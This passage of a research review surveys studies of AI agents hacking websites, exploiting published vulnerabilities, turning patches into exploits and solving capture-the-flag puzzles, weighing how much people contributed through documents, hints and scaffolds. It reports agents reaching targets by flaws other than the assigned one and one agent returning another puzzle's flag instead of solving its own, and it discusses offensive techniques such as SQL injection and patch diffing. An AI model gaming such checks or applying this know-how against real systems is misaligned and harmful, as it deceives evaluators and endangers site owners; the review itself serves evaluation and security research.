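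Rohlf also noticed that, in one of the two attacks described in the paper, GPT-4 "read the source code" and learned something about the site's SQL query. A site's queries are normally in its back-end code, which visitors cannot see, so Rohlf thought the agent may have had access to that code. GPT-4 may instead have looked at the code that every browser receives and inferred the rest. The paper does not make clear which happened. If Rohlf's reading is right, at least that attack was closer to a white-box test than to an attack by an outsider. Rohlf considered this acceptable for widely used open-source software, but pointed out that the code a business writes for itself is seldom public.

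Two further objections are weaker. Rohlf found the instruction to "hack the website" strangely imprecise and would have given an attacking agent a much clearer objective. That makes sense in a real attack, but in an experiment a vague instruction makes the task harder and the result more informative, provided that the agent really received nothing more specific. Rohlf also thought the success rates were low for a model that had probably cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but an attacker pays only to use the model.

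None of this shows that people secretly helped the agent during its runs, and Rohlf does not suggest that they did. Rohlf denies in the title that agents can hack websites autonomously, but argues in the article only that the paper had not shown that they did it better than existing software. That can be true even if the agent worked autonomously. The model chose its own steps and the scaffold carried them out, which was new for websites, even if the attacks were old.

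Kang, the senior researcher on the study, does not appear to have answered Rohlf point by point. In the university's article, Adams quotes Kang as saying that the work was, as far as Kang knew, the first of its kind. Adams also quotes Kang's remark to the security publication Dark Reading that GPT-4 "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do". Kang concedes part of Rohlf's case there, but compares the agent with a human expert, not with a scanner. No one outside the group appears to have repeated the experiment on the original fifteen sites, so the best evidence on how well such agents work comes from later tests on other sites.

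### A public benchmark

A year later, three of the five researchers took part in a much more open test, with published code and data. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) assembled 40 flaws that other people had found in real web applications. The name refers to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that numbers known flaws. All 40 affected free, open-source software, entered the US government's vulnerability database in May or June 2024 and carried its highest severity rating, "critical". Each one took between 5 and 24 hours of work to set up and reproduce.

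An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as the administrator, and a program checks which it has achieved. The benchmark has a "one-day" version, in which the agent receives a short public description of the flaw, and a "zero-day" version, in which it does not. The term "zero-day" is loose here because the flaw has been public since 2024.

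Zhu and colleagues tested three scaffolds with GPT-4o, OpenAI's model of November 2024. Their agents scored much lower than those in the fifteen-site study. The top score in the abstract is 13% with five attempts, or about 5 of the 40 flaws. In the introduction, this is the score for the one-day version, but in the results section it is the score for the zero-day version, and the one-day score is 25%. Either way, agents with a newer model than GPT-4 failed on at least three quarters of the flaws. Real applications were evidently harder than the fifteen test sites, which somewhat supports Rohlf's suspicion that the sites were simple.

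The benchmark is also relevant to the argument about scanners. One scaffold, a team of specialised agents under a supervisor, had access to sqlmap. The tool helps with reading from the database, which made up 68% of the team's successes in the zero-day version and 30% in the one-day version. In one run, an agent used sqlmap to confirm a flaw in a billing system. The supervisor then told it to write its own attack without the tool. After twelve failed attempts, the agent went back to sqlmap and got the data.

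In that run, the scanner carried out the attack better than the model did. But the agents also decided to look for SQL injection, recognised which table mattered and delivered its contents to the right place, steps that a person using sqlmap would normally have done. Language models and scanners are only partly alternatives, since an agent can run the scanner.

In another run, AutoGPT, the general-purpose program that had mostly written plans for Happe and Cito in 2023, received a description of a flaw in a payroll application. After a series of failed attacks, it broke in through a different and easier flaw in the login form. The benchmark counts this as a success, which is reasonable because a real intruder would not care which flaw let them in. However, this means a high score does not prove that an agent can exploit the particular flaws on the list.

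### What current models score

By early 2026, the strongest models had little room left to improve on this benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports scores of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and 87% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI used the zero-day version, and the models had to probe each application from outside without its source code. Each score is the average success rate of single attempts, with three attempts per flaw, which makes it a stricter measure than the one used less than a year earlier, when GPT-4o scored 13%. OpenAI later reported slightly higher scores for GPT-5.5 in the same set-up.

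The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI used its own scaffold and ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because of technical difficulties with the rest. The flaws and the benchmark's code had also been public for some time, so the newer models may have been trained on them. These factors probably don't explain most of the rise from 13% to 90%, which is consistent with PentestGPT v2's score of up to 91% on a different set of web tasks.

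OpenAI's security experts consider the flaws relatively straightforward, and the company does not treat the result as proof of great hacking ability. It uses the benchmark mainly to measure consistency. GPT-4's main weakness in the fifteen-site study was inconsistency, and more than half its attempts failed.

Open models no longer score zero either. In *CyberEvolver* (2026), Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited 37.5% of the 40 flaws in the zero-day version when it had up to 16 attempts at each. That is far below OpenAI's results, even though Kimi had many more attempts, but it makes outdated Invicti's 2024 view that widespread hacking with models other than OpenAI's was still far off. Anyone can run an open model on their own hardware, where no company can block them, and Invicti's chief security researcher had described that prospect as the really dangerous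 one.

For *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security company Irregular built ten websites and services around flaws like those found in real businesses, and tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on them. The models were highly proficient when given a specific task. With less direction, which is closer to a real attack, they were less effective and cost more to run. The fifteen-site study could not measure this difference because its agent never knew the flaw in advance.

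The best models can now exploit single web flaws fairly easily, so developers increasingly test whole intrusions, in which breaking into a website may be only the first step. OpenAI has fifteen such scenarios on simulated networks. In one, the model has to exploit a web application and then use that access to move into a company's internal network. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 15 at least once in 16 attempts. OpenAI cautions that these networks are tidier than real ones and that no defenders are watching them.

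OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) rates the model "Critical" for hacking because it can find and exploit unknown flaws. It is the first OpenAI model to reach this level. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 59% on ten long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed nine of the ten at least once.

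## Instructions, documents and vulnerability descriptions supplied in advance

GPT-4 attacked the fifteen test websites without human help, but its score depended heavily on what the researchers had given it beforehand. An agent prepared this way still runs unattended, but some of the knowledge it uses comes from the researchers rather than the model. Experimenters have given agents general reading about hacking, a one-line hint, a public description of the flaw or the patch that fixes it.

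### Background documents and a detailed instruction

Fang and colleagues measured the effect of their own preparation with an ablation, which removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes. They ran the GPT-4 agent with both the six documents and the detailed instruction, with each alone, and with neither. No person took part in any of the runs. The agent's pass-at-5 score fell from 73.3% with both to about 13% (two of the fifteen flaws) with neither, which is close to GPT-3.5's score.

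Removing only the documents or only the detailed instruction also greatly reduced the agent's success. In either case, it exploited none of the hard flaws and few of the medium ones. Removing the documents had the larger effect.

The instruction encouraged the model to be creative, to see promising strategies through and to try new ones after a failure. The researchers had found that agents often failed to do these things. The instruction gave some general guidance on when to persist and when to change course, but no information about any particular site. People therefore also contributed a little to choosing the next step.

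Of the six documents, one was a general guide to web hacking, two covered SQL injection, two covered cross-site scripting and one covered making a server fetch pages that outsiders can't reach. The agent exploited six of the eight flaws in the last three categories and five of the other seven. If the documents had helped mainly by giving instructions for particular flaws, one would expect a bigger difference. But the general guide may have covered some of the other flaws, and the numbers are too small to draw a firm conclusion.

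The agent received no human feedback in either condition, so the ablation does not show that it was any less autonomous during its runs than Fang and colleagues claimed. But the 73.3% score measures GPT-4 together with a package that people with some knowledge of security had put together, and without that package the score fell to 13%.

An attacker could reuse such a package against any site, but someone would have to find information about the specific flaw in each new target. The documents were also public, so a model with a search engine could in principle have found similar ones, though the ablation did not test whether GPT-4 would have done so.

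### One-line hints on Linux machines

In *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), Happe, Kaplan and Cito tested more specific help. The study extends the work on the Python script that broke into a Linux machine, and the figures below come from its 2025 revision. They set up twelve virtual machines, each with a single flaw. As before, the model started with an ordinary user account and had to gain full control, usually within 60 rounds.

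In some runs, the model's instructions included a one-line hint from the start, for example that the administrator might be reusing a password. The hints stood in for the checklists human testers use or a colleague's suggestion. The researchers also had a professional penetration tester with seven years' experience try to hack the machines.

| Who attacked the machines | Solved without hints (of 12) | Solved with hints (of 12) |
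|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, keeping summarised notes | 8 | 10 |
| Professional penetration tester | 9 | 11 |

A one-sentence hint doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score and tripled GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Hints also helped the professional tester, but the comparison is slightly unfair because the tester got them only for machines they had failed to break into the first time. Some of their gain may have come from having a second try.

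Most of the hints named only a type of weakness, but a few pointed to a particular file that the system used at regular intervals. On those machines, the agent had much less searching to do.

A change to the scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from four machines to eight, as much as the hints did, without any added information from people. After each command, the program prompted the model to update a short list of what it knew about the machine, and used this list in place of the full record of past commands. The same change did not help GPT-3.5 Turbo. For GPT-4 Turbo, at least, some of the apparent lack of knowledge was a failure to use what it had already seen.

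Background documents, which had made a large difference in the website study, made no clear difference here. Happe and colleagues took the parts of a public hacking guide relevant to the twelve flaws, about 67,000 tokens, and added them to GPT-4 Turbo's input. With the guide, the model solved five machines. Without it, the model solved four with an 8,000-token input limit, and eight with the larger limit and twice as many rounds. The researchers concluded that the guide added nothing to what the model had learned in training.

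That may be true of these Linux techniques, which are widely documented online. The documents in the website study may also have helped by directing the agent's attention, which a 67,000-token guide does much less well. But with only one recorded run per machine in each condition, a difference of one or two machines could easily be luck.

### Public descriptions of the flaw

A public description of a vulnerability usually reveals much more than a hint. A reported flaw in published software normally gets a CVE catalogue entry, which names the software and summarises the problem. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (April 2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues reported what GPT-4 could do with such descriptions.

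"LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities" describes tests on 15 real flaws reproduced in a sandbox, 14 from the CVE catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities and one from an academic paper. Most were in web applications, but some were in other software, including a Python package and a tool for running programs in isolated containers. The agent had a browser, a command line, a code interpreter, web search and detailed instructions. People judged afterwards whether each attack had worked.

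With the description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts, and 40% of all its attempts succeeded. Without it, GPT-4 exploited one flaw (7%). The nine other models from the website study exploited none, even with the description.

Two well-known security programs, ZAP and Metasploit, also scored zero. Testing them partly answers Rohlf's complaint that the website study had included no existing tools. But the researchers could not run the programs on several of the flaws, and they note that the programs do not exploit flaws on their own. The zero scores are therefore weak evidence of what a person could have done with the same software.

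Fang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Their more detailed results suggest that it needed the vulnerability description for both. Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. The description probably also included the flaw's location and what would trigger it.

The agent averaged 21.3 actions without the description and 24.3 with it, so it wasn't simply giving up early. It typically tried different versions of one kind of attack, such as SQL injection, without moving on to another kind.

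In CVE-Bench, however, a description made hardly any difference to agents using GPT-4o. *CyberEvolver* lists the best original scores as 10% without the description and 12.5% with it, a difference of one flaw. It also gives estimates from a July 2025 audit, which found that faulty grading had inflated one of the scores obtained with the description to about 57.5%. The corrected score was about 12.5%.

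The two studies used different flaws, models and scaffolds, so the contrast has several possible explanations. The applications in CVE-Bench may have been harder to attack, even for an agent that knew their flaws. The agent in the one-day study may also have had access to something more useful than the description.

### Published exploits and web search

Rohlf (2024) suspected this in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, published on 21 April. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. All were simple, most were only a few lines long, and the US government's vulnerability database linked to each. Since the agent could search the web, Rohlf argued that it had probably found and used these exploits, acting as an "intelligent scanner and crawler", without working out any attack from the description.

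Rohlf also gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without giving it web access, and the model failed. The description left out a detail that the attack required and that the public exploits contained. This test covered only one flaw and was done by hand in an ordinary session, but the researchers should have run the same kind of test on all 15.

GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended in November 2023, so it can't have been relying only on memory. But the agent could have found exploits through web search, so this result does not answer the objection.

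The drop from 87% to 7% also doesn't show whether GPT-4 worked out its attacks from the descriptions or mainly used them to look up exploits. Removing the descriptions would hurt just as much in the second case, because GPT-4 would no longer know what to search for. Running the agent with the description but without web search would have distinguished the two.

Copying probably does not account for all of GPT-4's successes. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws, and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so it exploited at least two for which Rohlf found none, though Rohlf may have missed some. The other nine models got the same descriptions and failed every time, and GPT-4 failed in 60% of its attempts. So even if GPT-4 was following published instructions, carrying them out on a working system took some skill.

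Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium, told the technology news site The Stack that the paper "shows no real evidence". That is too harsh, since the paper reports scores and describes how the researchers obtained them. But they withheld their instructions at OpenAI's request and did not publish the agent's outputs, so outsiders could not check which web pages the agent had read. Those records would have resolved most of the dispute.

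Whether finding and adapting a published exploit counts as autonomous exploitation depends on what one wants to know. It does count if the question is who did the work during the run. The agent chose to search, picked out what was relevant, adapted it and carried out the attack. Professional penetration testers work in much the same way. In earlier interviews that Happe and colleagues cite, testers reported spending most of their time on known vulnerabilities and insecure settings, and almost none looking for new flaws.

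An agent's use of a published exploit is not evidence that the model could devise one. An agent that depends on published exploits is dangerous to anyone who is slow to install updates, but only after someone else has published the exploit. Fang and colleagues went beyond their evidence when they suggested that GPT-4 might be showing an "emergent capability", an ability that appears rather suddenly as models improve. The titles of Rohlf's article and the earlier one both overstate their arguments.

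### Specialist agents in place of the description

In June 2024, most of the same group reported on an agent system that was not given the descriptions (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues 2024, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*). It used several agents, each with its own role, because a single agent tended to stick to one kind of attack. This time, the researchers checked that the agents did not look up the flaws online.

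A planning agent first explores the website and decides what looks worth attacking. It then passes instructions to a manager, which chooses among six specialists. Four each handle one type of flaw, one operates the ZAP scanner, and one is a general web hacker. The specialists report back, and the manager can send them out again with better instructions or call a different one, so the SQL specialist doesn't have to change its approach if SQL injection fails.

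In the March 2025 revision of the paper, the team of agents exploited 42% of 14 real web flaws in at least one of five attempts, and 18% of its attempts succeeded. The original version reported 53% on 15 flaws, according to *AutoPentest* (2025). In the revised results, the team scored twice as high as a single GPT-4 agent without the vulnerability descriptions, but a single agent with them scored up to 1.8 times as high as the team. ZAP and Metasploit again scored zero.

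All 14 flaws were already public, so they were "zero-day" only in the loose sense that they became public after the model's training data ended. Schneier, a security expert, similarly wrote in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* (2024) that the models "aren't finding new vulnerabilities". The agents still had to rediscover the flaws, which is much harder than exploiting them from a description.

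People still prepared the system by deciding which specialists to build, collecting five or six documents for each one and giving the SQL specialist sqlmap. Nine of the 14 flaws were of types that had their own specialist. These types are among the most common on websites and any attacker would probably have chosen them too, so the advantage is smaller than it may seem.

The researchers also customised the instructions for each flaw, to give the agents "the necessary information, such as a user account". Providing a user account is fair, as in a grey-box test. But the researchers did not publish the instructions, so readers cannot tell whether they contained anything else that narrowed the search. The agents had some help, though certainly less than in the one-day study.

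Zhu and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. The share of successful attempts fell by about half without the documents, and by the same amount when general-purpose agents replaced the specialists. It fell to one thirteenth of its original level when the researchers removed the planner and manager and called specialists at random. Choosing which specialist to call evidently mattered more than either the documents or the specialization, and in this system a model made that choice.

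One flaw in the ticket-reservation program alf.io appears in both studies. GPT-4 exploited it when given the description, but the team of agents never found it because the attack involved a web address that the site did not mention anywhere. According to Rohlf, the attack required little more than visiting that address. The description had therefore supplied almost everything that was hard about it.

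Supplying the vulnerability description also lowered the cost of a successful exploit. The average was $8.80 in the one-day study, where the agent had the description, and about $24.40 with the team of agents, which worked without it. A single run cost a similar amount in both, so the difference comes mostly from the team's larger number of failed runs.

### Exploits built from patches

Newer tests give agents different information and use much harder targets. The 2026 results discussed here were all obtained with the models' safeguards switched off. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of its models on flaws in Firefox and Windows. "N-day" is another name for what this report calls a one-day vulnerability. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a large benchmark built from known flaws in ordinary programs,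 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and in Linux. *CyberBinGym* (November 2026) gives agents the least information of the three.

| Test | What the agent received about the flaw | Number of flaws | Exploited by the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | The change to the source code, its severity rating, and the program before and after the fix | 18 | 8 (44%) |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | The compiled program before and after the fix, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's advisory | 21 | 8 (38%) |
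| ExploitGym | The source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | 898 | 157 (17%) |
| CyberBinGym | The compiled program before and after the fix | 100 | 20 (20%) |

The percentages are not comparable with each other or with the 87% from the 2024 study of one-day vulnerabilities, because the tests differ in what counts as success and how much time the agents had. Browser engines and operating systems are also far harder to attack than most of the software in that study.

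In the Anthropic tests and CyberBinGym, the main clue is the patch. A patch has to change the faulty part of the program, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see where the flaw was. A specialist used to need days or weeks to work out how to attack the old version, which gave everyone else time to install the update. Xiao and colleagues cite the WannaCry attack of 2017, which came 59 days after Microsoft's patch.

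Their experiment addresses Rohlf's objection because the models had no internet access and the Windows flaws were newer than every model's training data, so the models could not look up or remember a published exploit. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, still went from the patch to full control of the test machine for eight of the 21 flaws, and no other model did so for any of them.

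Not every recent test takes this precaution. *AXE* (2026) criticises another evaluation on the CVE-Bench flaws because its model's training data extended past the date the flaws were published. Such a model may appear to work out an exploit when it is reproducing one from its training data.

People also prepared the material in Anthropic's tests. They selected the flaws, ran the software that compares the two versions of Windows, and set up test machines on which the agent could already run programs. They also split the Firefox test into two steps, in which the models first had to crash the old version and then received a successful crash file as the starting point for the exploit. But nobody told the models how to exploit anything, and nearly all the material was either public or the output of ordinary analysis software.

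Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without special expertise. Their own figures are somewhat higher. The eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours, and the eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or roughly $2,000 each. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine on its own, not the whole browser. The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

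ExploitGym's agents received much more help than those in the other tests, but sometimes did not use it. Claude Mythos Preview broke into 226 of the targets, but a check by other AI agents found that in 69 of these cases it had not used the flaw it was given. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke into 210, and the check found that in 90 of these it had not used the given flaw. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the first one. In a few cases, it decided that the first flaw could not be exploited and looked for another.

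Wang and colleagues leave these cases out of the main score because they wanted to measure how well agents exploit a particular flaw. The cases are among the benchmark's most interesting results on who supplied the knowledge, because the agent found the decisive flaw without anyone pointing it out. The researchers warn, however, that the agent may sometimes have had prior knowledge of flaws in older versions of the software.

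The scores also depended on defences being switched off. When the researchers repeated the successful attacks with standard protections on, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 45 of its 157 cases and GPT-5.5 in 21 of its 120. OpenAI's normal safety filters stopped GPT-5.5 before it used any tools in 88% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest.

CyberBinGym comes closest to the position of an attacker on the day an update appears. Its agents receive only the two compiled versions of the program, without source code or any information about the flaw. The researchers also strip out the labels that would make the compiled versions easier to read. The best agent worked out what the flaw was in 88% of cases and exploited it in 20%. For these programs, understanding the flaw has become the easier part if the agent has the patch. Software makers can withhold a detailed description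 of a flaw, but they have to send the patch to everyone who uses the program.

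## Choosing the next step and checking the result without human help

An agent that starts with good documents, or even a description of the flaw, still has to decide what to try next and recognise when it has succeeded. A person watching the run can help with both, for example by suggesting another approach or pointing out that the attack has not worked yet. Researchers can measure that help by running the same model on the same tasks with and without a person. Some have tried this with capture-the-flag puzzles, but most published comparisons also changed something else.

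### A student contest and two ways of working

Shao and colleagues took their puzzles from the qualifying round of CSAW, a student security competition at New York University. In November 2023, they used 26 of them in a side contest where a language model had to produce the solutions. Eight teams took part, all using ChatGPT, and each solved between 2 and 12 puzzles, about six on average.

The students decided some of the steps themselves. In one puzzle, players had to turn a text file of numbers into a QR code and scan it to get the flag. Both teams that solved it told ChatGPT to generate a QR code. Another team gave ChatGPT the files of an Android app one by one and asked what each did. Once the team understood the flaw, it asked for code that would produce the flag.

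The researchers then tested the models on the puzzles themselves, first with a person running each model's scripts and judging its answers. GPT-4 solved 11 of 21 puzzles this way, Anthropic's Claude solved 6 and Google's Bard solved 2. The paper calls these results "fully automated" in both its text and the caption of its results table, but it presents them in the section on work with a person in the loop and reports the automated loop separately.

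It is unclear how many of GPT-4's 11 solutions depended on hints. The paper describes one hint to another model, DeepSeek Coder, which failed a puzzle whose answer was an image. Without giving it any hacking knowledge, the researchers told it to generate an image with its Python code, and it then wrote a correct program.

In the automated loop, GPT-4 solved 12 of 26 puzzles (46%), GPT-3.5 solved 6, and the open model Mixtral solved 5. GPT-4 scored 52% with a person involved, but the six-percentage-point difference does not measure what the person added.

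For one thing, the sets of puzzles were different. With a person in the loop, the researchers left out the four web puzzles because the models had no access to them. In the automated loop, GPT-4 succeeded in 16% of its attempts on web puzzles, so it must have solved at least one. It therefore solved at most 11 of the other 22, almost the same as the 11 of 21 solved with a person.

The researchers also gave the automated loop more attempts, running it ten times on each puzzle. When a person was involved, they gave up after three wrong answers in a row, though they sometimes restarted the conversation. The extra attempts probably raised the automated loop's score a good deal. The paper's breakdown of GPT-4's failures is consistent with 180 failed runs out of 260, which would leave about 80 successes, or 31%.

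The four cryptography puzzles are the clearest sign that the person made a difference. GPT-4 solved two of them with a person's help but none in 40 automated attempts. Shao and colleagues could not explain why all the automated attempts failed.

### What replaced the person in the automated loop

The researchers prepared the machine for the automated loop and also chose which tools to offer the model, a choice a human tester would make without help. They offered the tools for taking compiled programs apart only on puzzles that called for them, because on other puzzles the model had been distracted by these tools and tried to use them on ordinary Python scripts.

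A paused model received a stock message telling it to continue. The message contained no information about the puzzle, but the model would have stopped without it, so the model did not decide to persist entirely on its own.

The model could check a flag with a separate tool, so it could try a doubtful answer and keep working if the answer was wrong. The program also searched the model's output for the correct flag and ended the run as a success if the flag appeared, even if the model had not recognised it as the answer.

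GPT-4's failures show where a person might have helped. It returned no solution or gave up in 36.67% of them, offered a wrong flag in 29.44%, and used the command line incorrectly in 25%. Faulty code, missing files and connection problems made up most of the rest.

A competent tester could have corrected many of the command errors without knowing the solution. The wrong flags are more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on an unattended agent, because they could be identified only by checking them against the answer key. If there were 180 failures, about 53 of the 260 runs, or one in five, ended with a wrong flag.

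Later agents still often gave up. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) attributes 36.81% of its agent's failures on a set of university-level puzzles to giving up. On easier puzzles, giving up caused only one failure.

### GPT-4's rank among 1,176 teams

Shao and colleagues also compared the automated loop with the 1,176 teams that had played in the original qualifying round. The 12 puzzles GPT-4 solved were worth 1,319 points, which would have put it in 135th place. They conclude that it outperformed 88.5% of human players.

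That ranking overstates how well GPT-4 did against the human teams. GPT-4 had ten runs at each puzzle and got the points if any of them succeeded. The researchers had also removed 11 of the round's 37 puzzles, nine of them because they depended heavily on human involvement. Rescoring the human teams on the same 26 made the comparison fairer, but those teams had divided their time among all 37.

Most of the competing teams were also weak. The median team scored 225 points, while the best scored 5,967. GPT-4 solved nearly half the puzzles but earned only about a fifth of the available points, because it mostly solved puzzles that many teams had also solved, which were worth fewer points.

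*CTFusion* (2026) tested agents in live contests. In one contest in July 2025, its best agent came 90th of 1,059 teams, in the top 9%. But only 375 teams had solved anything, and it was in the top 24% of those. In another contest that month, an agent using GPT-4.1 came 335th of 985, slightly below the middle of the 642 teams that solved at least one puzzle.

### An early unattended baseline

InterCode-CTF, a benchmark from *InterCode* (2023), tested agents without human help before Shao and colleagues' study. It has 100 puzzles from picoCTF, a practice platform for secondary-school students. Each puzzle has an instruction, a set of files and a hidden flag. The model works in an isolated container until it submits the flag or runs out of turns.

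*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) lists the main scores up to the end of 2024. EnIGMA, an agent in the table, can operate interactive programs such as debuggers.

| Agent | When reported | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in the original scaffold | 2023 | 40 of 100 |
| Google DeepMind's agent with Gemini 1.0 | March 2024 | 24 of 81 |
| EnIGMA | September 2024 | 72 of 100 |
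| Turtayev and colleagues' agent, five attempts | December 2024 | 81 of 85 |

The last agent missed only four puzzles, but Turtayev and colleagues had excluded 15 others. Twelve needed internet resources that were no longer available, two required the model to see images, and one had a flag that no longer matched. Even if all 15 counted as failures, the score would be 81%, twice that of the original GPT-4 agent.

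Their agent used GPT-4o, which wrote out its reasoning before each action, and o1-preview, which made a plan partway through. They also installed software that earlier runs had tried to use, and raised the limit from 10 turns to 30. With only 10 turns, agents had often found the flag but had no turns left to submit it. Some of the low early scores were therefore due more to the scaffold's limits than to the model's choices.

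Extra attempts also made a large difference. In a set-up close to the original, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 puzzles in one attempt and 53 in ten. GPT-4o's total rose from 26 to 43. A model may know the right step but try something else first, so a person who can recognise the better idea gets some of the same benefit without repeated runs.

OpenAI's test of GPT-4o produced much lower scores. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model solved 19% of high-school-level puzzles, none of the university-level ones and 1% of the professional ones, with ten attempts at each puzzle. It often started with a reasonable strategy but failed to try another when that strategy didn't work. Although the puzzles were different, Turtayev and colleagues reached 83% on InterCode-CTF with GPT-4o before they added the planning model, so OpenAI's scaffold probably brought out much less of the model's ability.

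An automatic check on the flag does not show how the agent got it. Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles, and it submitted nine correct ones. Seven took only one or two turns, perhaps because those puzzles were very easy. In another run, an agent working on one puzzle visited a web address belonging to a different puzzle and returned that puzzle's flag. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's training data included part of the benchmark.

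Researchers still use capture-the-flag puzzles to test weaker models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) tests small models that run on a user's own computer. After submitting a wrong flag, the agent may try again or stop.

### A person who sets one sub-task at a time

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) compared an autonomous agent with an assisted one on the same 33 penetration-testing tasks. Twenty-two were basic exercises, and 11 used publicly known flaws in real software. Each task ended with a hidden flag. Both agents used GPT-4o and carried out their own commands.

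The autonomous agent received the whole task at the start. A person gave the assisted agent one sub-task at a time. The agent worked on each sub-task alone and wrote a report, and the person then chose the next one.

| Tasks | Solved by the autonomous agent | Solved by the assisted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic exercises (22) | 6 (27%) | 13 (59%) |
| Flaws in real software (11) | 1 (9%) | 8 (73%) |
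| All (33) | 7 (21%) | 21 (64%) |

On the real software, the autonomous agent found the target machine every time but identified the vulnerable application in only about half the cases. It tended to rely on a network scan without looking more closely at the application. When it identified the application, it usually chose a suitable ready-made exploit but often set it up incorrectly. The assisted agent found the flaw in all 11 cases.

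The person in *AutoPenBench* divided up the work and also guided the agent through it. In one example instruction, the person tells the agent to keep looking for a weak configuration, which helps it choose the next step. In another, the person tells the agent that it has made a mistake and does not yet have full control of the machine, which corrects its conclusion that it has succeeded. Whoever gave these instructions presumably knew how to solve the tasks, but a tester on an unfamiliar system would not.

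The comparison still does not isolate the person's contribution. After each sub-task, the program cleared the assisted agent's memory and replaced it with the report. The autonomous agent kept a growing record and summarized it at each step. PentestGPT's developers had found that losing track of earlier findings most often caused failure, so a cleaner memory could account for some of the gain. A third agent, with the assisted agent's memory system and a fixed list of sub-tasks, would have separated the two effects.

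Luck also affected the results. The main results count a task involving a badly configured scheduled job as a failure for the autonomous agent, but the agent solved that task in four of ten further runs. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 7 solved tasks to 21.

Gioacchini and colleagues also measured how far the agents got on tasks they failed. This took more judgment than comparing two flags, which a program can do exactly, so GPT-4o read the record of each run and decided which intermediate steps the agent had completed. People then corrected its mistakes.

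### How two hints turned 72% into 80%

In *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Bakker and Hastings (2025) connected GPT-4o to Bandit, a free hacking game for beginners. The game has 33 levels, and completing one gives the player the password for the next. The researchers tested 25 of the levels. GPT-4o solved 18 without help and two more after a hint, and the paper reports an overall success rate of 80%.

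Both hints concerned how to choose the right scheduled job from a folder that contains several, with different numbers in their file names. A human player can guess that the right file has the number of the next level. GPT-4o did not know which level it was on and kept repeating the same commands. The researchers then added a sentence to its instructions with the number to look for, and it solved both levels.

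The model solved 18 of 25 levels, or 72%, in unattended runs. The 80% figure also counts two levels it solved after somebody watched it fail, worked out why and supplied the missing fact. Only failed levels received hints, so the hints could raise the score but not lower it.

The 72% is arguably too low, because human players know which level they are on and the hint partly restored information that the researchers' program had left out. To correct for this, the program should have told GPT-4o the level number from the start, on every level. If GPT-4o had still solved 20 levels, 80% would have been a fair unattended score.

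On two other levels, GPT-4o failed no matter what hints the researchers added. One of these levels required it to write a new script, but it kept trying to run the existing one.

The choice of levels affects the result more than the hints do. Bakker and Hastings left out eight levels, most of them because their program opened a new connection for every command and could not keep a session going. If those levels counted as failures, GPT-4o would have solved 55% unaided and 61% with hints. That would be a fair score for the whole system but not for the model, which might have solved some of the eight with a better program.

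### People and agents in live contests

The contest that Shao and colleagues studied has continued, and its organisers now ask teams to state how they divided the work. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analysed the main 2025 contest, in which teams had ten days to solve 16 puzzles. Each team could guide a model by hand, build an agent that worked without intervention, or combine the two.

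| Way of working | Teams | Average puzzles solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person guides the model | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous agent | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Combination | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

Xi and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to autonomy. The teams chose their own methods, and those able to build an agent probably had more experience. There were also only two autonomous teams and three mixed ones, so the averages could easily have come out in a different order.

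Participants were often passive even in conversations labeled "person guides the model". In 29 of 48 conversations, they mainly asked for an answer and let the model lead, and these conversations averaged fewer than two rounds. A language model assigned the labels, and two people who checked 15 of them agreed with 12.

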